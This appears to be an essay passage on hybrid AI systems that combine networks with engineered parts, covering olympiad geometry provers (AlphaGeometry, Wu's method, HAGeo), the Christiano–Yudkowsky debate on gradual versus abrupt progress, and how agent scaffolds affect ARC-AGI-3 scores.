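Suppose the program has already used a rule to deduce that AB is parallel to XY, so s(AB) = s(XY). Those two terms cancel, leaving s(BC) = s(YZ), so BC is parallel to YZ. The program then applies the rules to this new fact. It handles ratios of lengths the same way after taking logarithms. The program alternates between rules and algebra until neither produces a new fact, which takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

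The simplest example in the paper is a triangle ABC in which AB = AC. The task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal, and the prover gets stuck. It succeeds if someone adds the point D, the midpoint of BC:

1. BD = DC, because D is the midpoint.
2. AB = AC is given, and AD is a side of both small triangles.
3. Triangles ABD and ACD therefore have three pairs of equal sides, so their angles at B and C are equal.

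The rules could not have produced D, because they only relate points already in the diagram. Mathematicians call adding a point like this an auxiliary construction, and infinitely many are possible. Earlier programmers wrote heuristics for choosing them. One heuristic, from a set of 18, applies when OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, and extends AO beyond O by the same length.

### AlphaGeometry

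AlphaGeometry uses a language model to choose the constructions. The model receives the problem as text in a special geometry language and writes one construction, such as a point that completes a parallelogram. The prover then resumes with the new point. If the prover still finds no proof, the model adds another construction. The program explores as many as 512 sequences of constructions at once, for at most 16 rounds.

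Very few human geometry proofs exist in a form that a program can read, so Trinh and colleagues used the prover to make the training data. They generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts and let the prover deduce everything it could from each. For every deduced fact, the program traced back the points and steps that the proof needed. Some proofs used points that the conclusion did not involve. For example, one proof that HA is perpendicular to BC also needed two other points, D and E. The researchers moved such points out of the problem statement and into the proof, where they became examples of auxiliary constructions. This gave them 100 million different theorems with proofs, and about 9 million of the proofs contained a construction.

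The engineered prover did all the deduction when AlphaGeometry solved a problem, and it had also produced all of the network's training data. The network was small, with 151 million weights. It trained first on all the proofs and then only on those with constructions.

### The test on 30 problems

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 IMO geometry problems, the three quarters of those set since 2000 that their formal language could express. The table combines their results with the medallists' averages on the same problems, taken from *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024).

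| Method | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Prover with rules only | 7 |
| Prover with rules and algebra | 14 |
| The same, with constructions suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| The same, with hand-written heuristics for constructions | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry without the first training stage | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without the second training stage | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average bronze medallist | 19.3 |
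| Average silver medallist | 22.9 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 |

The comparison with human contestants is approximate. A contestant who earned four of a problem's seven points counts as having solved 0.57 of it, while a program gets either full credit or none. Contestants also read the problems in their original wording, whereas AlphaGeometry needed them translated into a formal language.

Adding the algebra doubled the prover's score before any learning took place, and the language model then raised it by eleven problems. When GPT-4, OpenAI's general model at the time, suggested constructions to the same prover instead, it added only one problem, and it solved none when it wrote whole proofs itself.

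Most of the proofs in the first training stage contain no constructions, yet AlphaGeometry solved four fewer problems without that stage. Trinh and colleagues note that a good construction depends on what the prover can do with it, which the network could learn from those proofs. AlphaGeometry also solved four fewer problems, 21 in total, with a fifth of the training data, with 8 sequences of constructions instead of 512, or with two rounds instead of 16. It therefore still solved seven of the eleven extra problems after severe cuts to either training or search, which suggests that many of them did not need especially well-chosen points.

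### Wu's method

The first response from researchers using hand-engineered methods came within three months. It used a method the mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published in 1978, which replaces the diagram with coordinates and the geometric statements with polynomial equations.

For the isosceles triangle, let B be (0, 0), C be (2, 0) and A be (x, y). The given fact AB = AC becomes x² + y² = (x − 2)² + y², which simplifies to x − 1 = 0. The angles at B and C are equal if y/x = y/(2 − x), or 2y(1 − x) = 0. Dividing 2y(1 − x) by x − 1 leaves no remainder, so the conclusion follows from the given fact. The proof needs no midpoint or other added point. Real problems produce many large polynomials, and the computer can run out of memory.

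Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems with up to 48 hours for each. Sinha and colleagues translated the problems by hand for a different program, which solved 15 on a laptop, 14 of them within five seconds. The program could not express four of the problems, so it might otherwise have solved more. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's prover, without the language model, together solved 21. Wu's method and the full AlphaGeometry system together solved 27, more than the average gold medallist.

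The main drawback of Wu's method is that it produces no proof a person can follow. AlphaGeometry's proofs are readable, and a former olympiad gold medallist quoted in Understanding AI's *A DeepMind AI rivals the world's smartest high schoolers at geometry* called them "both verifiable and clean".

These results also make it difficult to estimate how many years of progress at the earlier rate AlphaGeometry's jump represents. The best published score rose from 10 to 25, but part of that gap existed only because nobody had run the old method well on these problems. There is also no yearly series of scores to show the earlier rate.

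### Random points and better heuristics

*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, December 2025) posed a more serious challenge. Duan, Liang and colleagues rewrote the prover, cutting its average running time from 43 seconds to under 2. The prover alone solved 15 of the 30 problems. When they added points at random and ran it again, up to thousands of times per problem, it solved 25.

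They then replaced most of the random choices with heuristics based on coincidences in the diagram. The program calculates coordinates for every point and checks, for example, whether the midpoint of a segment lies on an existing circle. If it does, the midpoint is probably useful, and the program may add it. This version, called HAGeo, solved 28 problems without a neural network or a graphics processor. Earlier heuristics had done worse because they followed fixed patterns and ignored such coincidences.

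Duan and colleagues also found an error in AlphaGeometry's published proof of a 2020 problem. One step assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. They therefore credit AlphaGeometry with solving 24 problems instead of 25.

A difference of one or two problems out of 30 means little, so the team collected 409 more olympiad-level problems. Users of a mathematics platform had rated their difficulty from 1 to 7. The methods that chose points at random or by heuristics got 2,048 attempts per problem.

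| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | Heuristic points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaGeometry. It ran with its original, slower prover, and the researchers cut its search from 512 sequences to 16 so that it would finish in time on one machine. All three methods ran their provers roughly the same number of times, but a faster prover gets further in each run. A cleaner test would use the same prover for the language model and the random points.

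How much the language model contributed therefore depends on what replaces it. Without it, the system solves eleven fewer problems, but it also cannot add points, so this ablation mostly measures the value of adding points rather than of learning which ones to add. When hand-written heuristics choose the points, with the same prover and a similar amount of computing, the gap shrinks to seven problems. Random points with a faster prover close it entirely. Testing a bad guess takes only a few seconds, so a program can try thousands. The language model seems mainly to have reduced the amount of search needed, which mattered more when the prover was slow.

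### AlphaGeometry 2 and the 2024 olympiad

DeepMind had meanwhile improved both the language model and the symbolic prover. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested the new version on every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024, which became 50 problems when translated into the system's formal language. It solved 42, compared with 27 for the first AlphaGeometry and 40.9 for the average gold medallist. Without the language model, the new prover solved 16.

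Much of the gain came from hand-made improvements to the geometry language. The old language could express 33 of the 50 problems and the new one 44, including problems about moving points. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of those 44, so at least nine of its fifteen additional solutions were to problems the old language could not express. The developers also rewrote the core of the prover, which cut the average time in a speed test from about 20 minutes to 3.4 seconds.

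Chervonyi and colleagues also used larger language models, based on Google's Gemini and trained on about 300 million theorems. The models now received a list of what the prover had already deduced, and several searches ran in parallel and shared the facts they proved. With one of these models trained for only 250 steps, the system solved 27 problems, as many as the complete first version. They did not try random points, so the same doubt applies to the 26 problems that AlphaGeometry 2 solved beyond its prover's 16. However, it solved all of the original 30 problems, two more than HAGeo.

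In July 2024, DeepMind used AlphaGeometry 2 on the olympiad's geometry problems and a second system, AlphaProof, on the other subjects. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. A neural network proposes the next step, a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's explores the possibilities, and Lean carries out each step and returns what remains to be proved.

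AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 30 seconds by adding a single point. AlphaProof solved three of the other five problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants had solved. Together they scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. AlphaProof needed two to three days for each problem, during which it trained on variations of that problem. Experts had translated all five problems into Lean by hand. Automatic translation was improving but not yet dependable; Gemini translated 33 of the 44 problems that could be expressed in AlphaGeometry's own language.

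### General models in 2025 and 2026

At the start of 2025, general models looked far from replacing these systems. In the comparison by Chervonyi and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini reasoning model solved none of the 50 geometry problems. The team also asked its own specialised models to write whole proofs without the prover. Most steps were sound, but no proof was complete. The researchers thought models might eventually manage without tools, but that tools would remain essential until the models became faster and stopped making things up.

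That happened within months, at least for olympiad problems. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points at the 2025 IMO, according to *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). Both used general language models that read the problems and wrote the proofs in ordinary language. In July 2026, the Chinese company RedNote scored the full 42 points with dots-note-3.0, the lightest model in its family.

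Huawei also announced a perfect score. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants matched it. RedNote said that the rules forbade human help during the test and that the olympiad's organisers received the solutions for grading. The investor Deedy Das gave the same problems to four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each.

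| Year | System | Score, out of 42 | What people supplied for the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Geometry rules, two formal languages, translations of the problems |
| 2025 | General models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 35 | Grading of the written proofs |
| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0, Huawei's Celia | 42 | Grading of the written proofs |

General models scored seven points more than the hybrid, the equivalent of one more problem, and the score rose by another seven the next year. Because the problems change every year, these gains are only a rough measure of progress. The larger change was that people no longer had to translate anything or build a separate system for geometry.

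General models displaced specialised geometry provers at the IMO because they could also handle the other subjects, not because they were better at geometry. AlphaGeometry 2 had already solved the only geometry problem of 2024 almost immediately, and HAGeo solved IMO geometry problems from 2024 and 2025 in under 20 seconds each. These specialised systems are still much cheaper to run than a large language model.

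### Finding a proof and verifying it

An engineered part can help find an answer or verify one that something else has found. AlphaGeometry's prover did both. It worked out every step except the constructions, and its rules were supposed to guarantee that each step was valid. AlphaProof separates the two jobs more clearly. Its network and search find the proof, and Lean's kernel, the core program that checks finished proofs, accepts or rejects it. The separation is incomplete because some Lean commands can work out short stretches of a proof, such as simple arithmetic, on their own.

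An engineered part that finds answers competes with the network, and developers can drop it once the network does the job better. It may survive if it is fast enough, as the hand-written search in Stockfish has. A verifier does not compete with the network and, if anything, becomes more useful as the network improves, because there are more and longer proofs to check. Verifiers also help train networks. AlphaProof learned from about 80 million formal problems, using Lean to check which of its attempts had succeeded.

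The general models of 2025 and 2026 could do without a formal verifier because Olympiad proofs are short enough for humans to grade. Research proofs can be far too long for that. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026), it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could have read that much in a day, but the same source reports that the Lean community certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks.

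Verifiers can have faults too. AlphaGeometry's symbolic prover combined many hand-coded rules and shortcuts, and Duan and colleagues suspect that a programming error caused the mistaken step in its 2020 proof. Lean reduces this risk because its kernel rechecks the whole proof, whichever commands produced it. But the kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Mistranslated problems did no harm in AlphaProof's training, since the system could still train on them, but people still have to check that the formal statement of a published theorem is the right one.

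## Arguments over whether hybrids smooth the handover

The best-known arguments about gradual and abrupt progress in AI concern how suddenly AI will change the world once it approaches human ability. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), expects the change to be fairly gradual. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has debated the question publicly since 2008, thinks it could be very abrupt. Neither based his case on hybrid systems, but both used game programs as evidence, and their arguments lead to opposite expectations about hybrids.

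### The case for smoothing

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. If it is nearly as useful, it brings most of the benefit, and the better version adds only a little. Christiano applied this to the world economy and predicted that output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

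A hybrid fits the description of a slightly worse version of an end-to-end system. A team that cannot yet build a good end-to-end translator can still train a network to do part of the job and leave the rest to the older components. The total gain then arrives in at least two steps, one when the network is added and one when the older components are removed. The first step should also be smaller, because developers can add a network sooner, while it is still too weak to do everything. In Go, the first hybrids only matched the older programs. In chess, however, the network was added two years later than it could have been, so gains that might have arrived separately came together in 2020.

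Hybrids may also show where a field is heading. Once a network does one module's work much better than hand-written code, developers have reason to try networks on the neighbouring modules. The first AlphaFold was an early sign of this kind, although experts who had seen its results still expected accuracy like AlphaFold 2's to arrive years later than it did.

The argument depends on what people are trying to improve. Humans differ little from chimpanzees biologically but have had a vastly greater effect on the world, which Yudkowsky takes as evidence that a small change in design can produce a huge leap. Christiano replies, in a passage quoted in their 2021 discussion, that evolution was not selecting for the ability to develop technology, and that features nobody is optimising often change rapidly. Developers, by contrast, are trying to make AI useful, so its usefulness should grow more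 smoothly. By this reasoning, a hybrid should smooth progress on the score developers are trying to raise, provided that enough of them are working on it.

### Smooth by which measure?

Yudkowsky accepts that one can always look back from a breakthrough and find earlier systems with most of the ingredients. But he denies that a system with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. AlphaGo added little to earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in Go. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

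One of Yudkowsky's examples is a hybrid, the first AlphaFold. It foreshadowed AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of determining protein structures. On the hardest proteins, the first AlphaFold closed about 40% of the gap in GDT score between the best conventional system and AlphaFold 2, but it made much less difference to whether a biologist could use a prediction instead of an experiment.

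Yudkowsky also suspects that people who like smooth graphs go looking for them. In a published conversation with Christiano and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he worries that someone could search the past for a metric that makes events look predictable. An essay on the dispute, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Years later, researchers identify the right measure and find that progress was steady all along, too late to be much help to the people who lived through it.

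The same objection applies to claims of a sudden jump, since anyone who wants to see one can choose a threshold, such as beating the best human player, that even slow progress will cross on a particular day. Choosing the metric before the event guards against this. Christiano points out that the graph of progress in Go used in the conversation dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Most of the scores in the six cases also meet this standard, since word error rate, BLEU, GDT and Elo were all in use before the networks that improved them. The Olympiad geometry score does not, because AlphaGeometry's own developers assembled the set of 30 problems.

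### Chess and Go in the 2021 exchange

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a prediction they could bet on, so they spent much of their time discussing the past. On 20 September 2021, Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether a graph of chess programs' strength over time would show a noticeable jump when neural evaluation arrived. Yudkowsky guessed that the curve would rise a bit more sharply for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, then level off, then jump for DeepMind's programs. He had no strong opinion, though, and noted that DeepMind had been aiming for generality instead of the greatest possible strength at chess.

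Christiano did not know the answer either. The next day, he posted the Swedish rating list. He thought its last data point included the first neural evaluations, and said it would take another data point, after developers had refined the networks, to see their real effect.

Stockfish's later tests partly settle the question, because they show that its network put it about two years ahead of trend and that progress then continued at roughly the old rate. Yudkowsky was right to expect a jump, but it was small, and several years of refinement did not make it large. Yudkowsky's curve also doesn't account for the 2008 jump on the Swedish list, which came from a conventional program and faster computers.

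For Go, Christiano worked out an estimate during the conversation and then changed it. He first measured progress in stones, because a weaker Go player can start with extra stones on the board and players often express a difference in strength as a number of stones. According to Christiano, programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. AlphaGo Fan was close to this trend. It was four or five stones stronger than the best program of four years earlier, and one of those stones came from more computing power during play. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero then added about eight stones, which put it seven to ten stones ahead. Christiano attributed about three of these to computing power, and concluded that DeepMind was perhaps six years ahead of schedule, or five after allowing for inflated ratings.

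Yudkowsky distrusted the unit. Elo was the obvious choice, and a graph of chess might also look different if someone drew it in pawn handicaps. Christiano explained that "stone" was just a name for a fixed Elo difference, 230 points in DeepMind's conversion, and then redid the calculation in Elo with an earlier rate of about 200 points a year:

3,200 Elo ÷ 200 Elo a year = 16 years of progress

16 years of progress − 5 years elapsed = 11 years ahead

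At least two of those years came from hardware, and games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences at the top of the scale. That suggested seven to nine years. In a later edit, Christiano settled on a best guess of about ten years and agreed that this was a lot more than five.

The new estimate raised Go to the level that AI Impacts calls a substantial discontinuity. It also showed how much careful estimates of the same event can differ depending on the method used.

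The ten years cover the whole period from the last conventional programs to AlphaGo Zero, so they do not show what the hybrids contributed. DeepMind's published ratings give a rough breakdown of the sixteen years of progress, counting 200 Elo as one year. The step from Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Fan equals about six years, improvements to the hybrid up to AlphaGo Master eight and a half, and the last step to Zero about one and a half. The hybrid stage therefore did split the gain in Go into smaller steps. But DeepMind made those eight and a half years of progress in only about fifteen months, so the change hardly looked gradual to outsiders.

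### Innovations and industries

Christiano's main explanation for why Go programs made a much larger jump than chess programs is that people had invested very little in playing Go well. In his discussion with Yudkowsky, he describes AlphaGo as what happens when a large laboratory takes over from an individual programmer in setting a field's records, while easy improvements are still available.

Yudkowsky summed up the wider disagreement as whether advanced AI would be more like an innovation or a performance measure for a whole industry, and Christiano agreed with that summary. In Christiano's view, innovations tend to have little effect at first, and by the time they matter they have become industries where many competitors make steady improvements. Yudkowsky offered the first aeroplane and the atomic bomb as counterexamples. Christiano replied that the aeroplane had to become much better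 before it was important. He said the bomb was closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, but that it had taken years of work and tens of billions of dollars in a country already outspending the others on weapons.

The cases fit this contrast fairly well. Chess programmers had competed for decades before the network arrived, and it put them only about two years ahead. So few people had worked on olympiad geometry that the best score for a 1978 method rose from 10 problems to 15 when another team ran it with different software. Translation fits less well. Large companies and many research groups had worked on phrase-based systems for over a decade, yet neural systems went from behind to well ahead between two annual competitions.

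### When entry is the jump

A hybrid can also make progress more abrupt, because developers can replace one part, keep the rest, and get the whole improvement in a single release. On Switchboard, changing one component cut speech recognition errors by a third, and Stockfish gained more than 90 Elo from one code change that added a neural network. That network could not have played well without the rest of Stockfish. Yudkowsky similarly argues that when nineteen of twenty ingredients are ready, adding the twentieth can have a very large effect.

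When the measure is the best score in a field, Christiano's argument also needs the slightly stronger premise that a worse version of the new system not only exists but also beats the old system. Otherwise the record will not move. Neural translators existed in 2014 and 2015 but trailed the best older systems and hybrids, so their early progress did not appear in the record. When they took the lead in 2016, about half of that year's improvement had gone into catching up. Hybrids had helped to raise the score that a purely neural system had to beat, which made the later jump in the record smaller but also made the progress behind it harder to see.

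### Gains held back by a bottleneck

Another argument against the idea that hybrids smooth the handover is that their engineered parts may limit what a good network can achieve, so that replacing those parts brings several years of improvement at once.

Suppose a system has two stages, and both must succeed for the answer to be right. If the first succeeds with probability a, the second succeeds with probability b, and their failures are independent, the system succeeds with probability ab.

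| Step | a | b | System, ab | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages engineered | 0.60 | 0.70 | 42% | |
| Network replaces the first stage | 0.80 | 0.70 | 56% | +14 points |
| Network improves | 0.95 | 0.70 | 66.5% | +10.5 points |
| Network replaces the second stage | 0.95 | 0.98 | 93.1% | +26.6 points |

The last step adds more to the score than the first two combined. If the developers had replaced the second stage first, with a still at 0.60, the score would have risen from 42% to 58.8%, a gain of 16.8 points. The replacement raises b by 0.28 in both cases, but it raises the score by 0.28 × a, so the gain is larger when the first stage is better. As long as b remains at 0.70, no network in the first stage can raise the whole system's score above 70%.

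The same arithmetic makes entry less abrupt. In the second row, a improves by 20 points but the system improves by only 14. Yudkowsky uses this idea to explain why world output grows so smoothly. Production goes through many interdependent stages, so a leap in one barely moves the total. He therefore expects AI to have little effect on world output until it can bypass the other stages entirely. In the example, the bottleneck shifts some of the gain from entry to exit. The hybrid still divides the 51-point total into three steps, but the largest comes at the end.

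Christiano considered a related case, the removal of the last humans from an otherwise automated process. He expects that by then the humans will be improving the output modestly, and that removing them will not suddenly speed everything up. Yudkowsky replied that this poorly described how humans stopped being needed to play Go.

Which of them is right about a given hybrid depends on how its parts work together. Christiano's view fits hybrids whose parts do overlapping work. Suppose a network finds the answer with probability a, an older part finds it with probability b, and the system fails only when both fail. If their failures are independent, the system succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), and removing the older part lowers this probability by b(1 − a). The older part therefore adds less as the network improves. With b at 0.50, removing it lowers the success rate by 20 percentage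 points when a is 0.60 but only 2.5 when a is 0.95. The contribution of Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation shrank in this way, from about 20 Elo to about 2.

AlphaGeometry is the clearest example of a chain. Its first formal language could express only 33 of the 50 olympiad problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 with a richer language. If it had used the old language and solved the same share of the problems it could express, it would have solved only 31 or 32. DeepMind gained the other ten or eleven by extending the language by hand, so developers can remove a bottleneck without replacing the engineered part with a learned one.

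The evidence for a bottleneck is weaker in translation and protein folding. Moving away from hybrids brought large gains in both fields, but the networks also became much better at the same time, which would have raised the old systems' scores too.

### Built-in knowledge and computing power

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program through trial and reward), made a historical argument of this kind in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. According to Sutton, researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which is satisfying and helps in the short term. In the long run, he argues, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge gets in the way of general methods that keep improving as computing power grows. His examples include chess, Go and speech recognition.

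The essay also considers how people spend their time, which the two-stage example leaves out. A team that works on better hand-made features has less time for the general method, and the features complicate the program, making it harder to benefit from more computing. On this view, a successful hybrid could delay its successor and leave it a larger gap to close.

Speech recognition supports the first half of the argument. Cepstral coefficients, the carefully designed features that had helped Gaussian mixture models, became a slight handicap for neural networks. Companies also kept their hybrids for years, partly because they had invested so much in them. However, the delay was limited because other researchers were already working on end-to-end models. In translation, the old search method suited networks that used only the last few words, which discouraged researchers from using better networks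 with it.

Other cases fit Sutton's argument less well. KataGo learned considerably faster with its hand-made inputs, and Stockfish's developers added new ones more than five years after adding a neural network. AlphaFold 2 had a lot of built-in geometry and was the most accurate system of its time, though simpler networks have since become competitive. Built-in knowledge seems to substitute for data and computing power. It holds back developers who have plenty of both, but may be the only practical option for those who don't. Sutton also counts search among the general methods, so AlphaGo Zero's tree search fits his argument. Stockfish's search is harder to classify because it contains many chess-specific rules.

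### The hybrids nobody hears about

Most well-known hybrids succeeded, so conclusions drawn only from AlphaGo, Stockfish and the first AlphaFold would overstate how reliably adding a network to an engineered system produces a jump. The speech hybrids of the 1990s did not displace the older method, and earlier attempts to put networks into alpha-beta search fell short of the best chess programs. Many other such hybrids were probably never published. In the discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano similarly argues that a research project returning ten times its cost is not surprising if people picked it out because it worked so well.

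Selection also happens inside a laboratory, because outsiders see only the versions that a company chooses to reveal. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page on a personal wiki, asks how many designs DeepMind tried before AlphaGo and how good the second best was. If the team discarded many versions, each a little better than the last, a graph of all of them would be smoother than the public record. The discarded versions are relevant to how the technology advances, but only the published ones affect how much warning other people get.

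The choice of fields creates another bias. All six cases had a hybrid stage, so they cannot show how large the jump would have been without one. A proper test would compare them with fields that went straight from engineered to end-to-end systems, matched for investment, data and task difficulty. There are probably too few fields for that. The trends that AI Impacts studied are also biased, because its researchers looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps.

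### Language-model agents in hand-written scaffolds

The most common hybrids of 2026 may be language-model agents. A language model only produces text, so developers write a program, called a scaffold or harness, that sends it information, carries out the actions specified in its output and calls it again. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the harness determines which tools the model can reach, what information it keeps between requests and how it manages the model's context (the text the model receives with a request).

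A scaffold could smooth progress by letting today's model do what a later one will manage without help, but it could also be a bottleneck. ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions, offers evidence of both. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and is scored on how few actions it needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the test, describes two official setups. The standard one gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other uses an adapter for the memory features that the model's developer provides.

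OpenAI had found out how much those features matter when its model GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the result to two settings. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before they act, and the standard setup deleted it after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI instead kept the private reasoning and, when the record grew too long, replaced the older material with a summary, a technique called compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

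The adapter for OpenAI's later models does the same two things. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, whose figure Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

| Model | Standard setup | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
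| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games only | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The adapter only stops the surrounding program from discarding the model's work. It contains no knowledge of the games, unlike the ladder inputs in KataGo or the heuristics in a geometry prover. The difference of about 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore mostly reflects how much an unsuitable scaffold can lower a model's score, and is a poor measure of how much human engineering adds. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning kept and long records summarised, so the standard setup resembles an ablation without retraining, which removes something a network has learned to rely on. ARC Prize argues that the standard setup allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a truly general AI should be able to cope with it.

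With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort had little effect on its score. Across the six levels ARC Prize tested, scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. On the standard setup, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Surprisingly, the model did better there with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than at the lowest setting (17.5%). One possible reason is that, with reasoning off, the model puts more of its thinking into notes it can keep, rather than into private reasoning that it loses.

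Newer models clearly need less help in one sense. GPT-6.2 Astra scored far higher without the adapter than GPT-5.6 Sol did with it, even though Sol's 38.3% came from the public games, on which it had done better than in the official test. But the gap between scores with and without the adapter has not closed. It was 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 37 for GPT-6 Astra and 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The last two gaps might have been larger if the adapted scores had not reached the top of the scale.

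The better scaffold also didn't smooth the jump from one model to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the standard setup and about 62 points higher with reasoning kept, though the second figure compares public games with hidden ones. The scaffold did bring some of the gain forward, as Christiano's argument predicts. Anyone who had seen the 38.3% in July would have been less surprised by GPT-6 Astra's score than someone who had seen only the 7.8%. ARC Prize still calls GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change". Its researchers had expected models to need many more actions than people even after they could solve the games. But once a model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, and with the adapter GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. This looks more like the thresholds that Yudkowsky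 describes.

Scaffolds can add even more to other models. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 completed every level in the developers' own open-source harness but scored 30.16% without it. The comparison is fair only if both scores come from the same games, since the public games seem to be easier. Teams in the ARC Prize competition, whose winning programs are open source and run offline, have also made rapid progress. According to Faisal, the best score on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of visual puzzles, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026 through symbolic reasoning and adapting the system during the test. The winner of the ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's result on the standard setup, though possibly on different games.

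In another experiment, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own code. The model built tools for each game, including programs that read the board, searched for moves and kept notes. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a path, then added programs to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols and check its predictions against what happened. These programs serve the same purpose as the engineered components in older hybrids, applying explicit rules for a particular domain, but the model wrote them. More capable models might therefore lead to systems that run more of this rule-based code, even as people write less of it.
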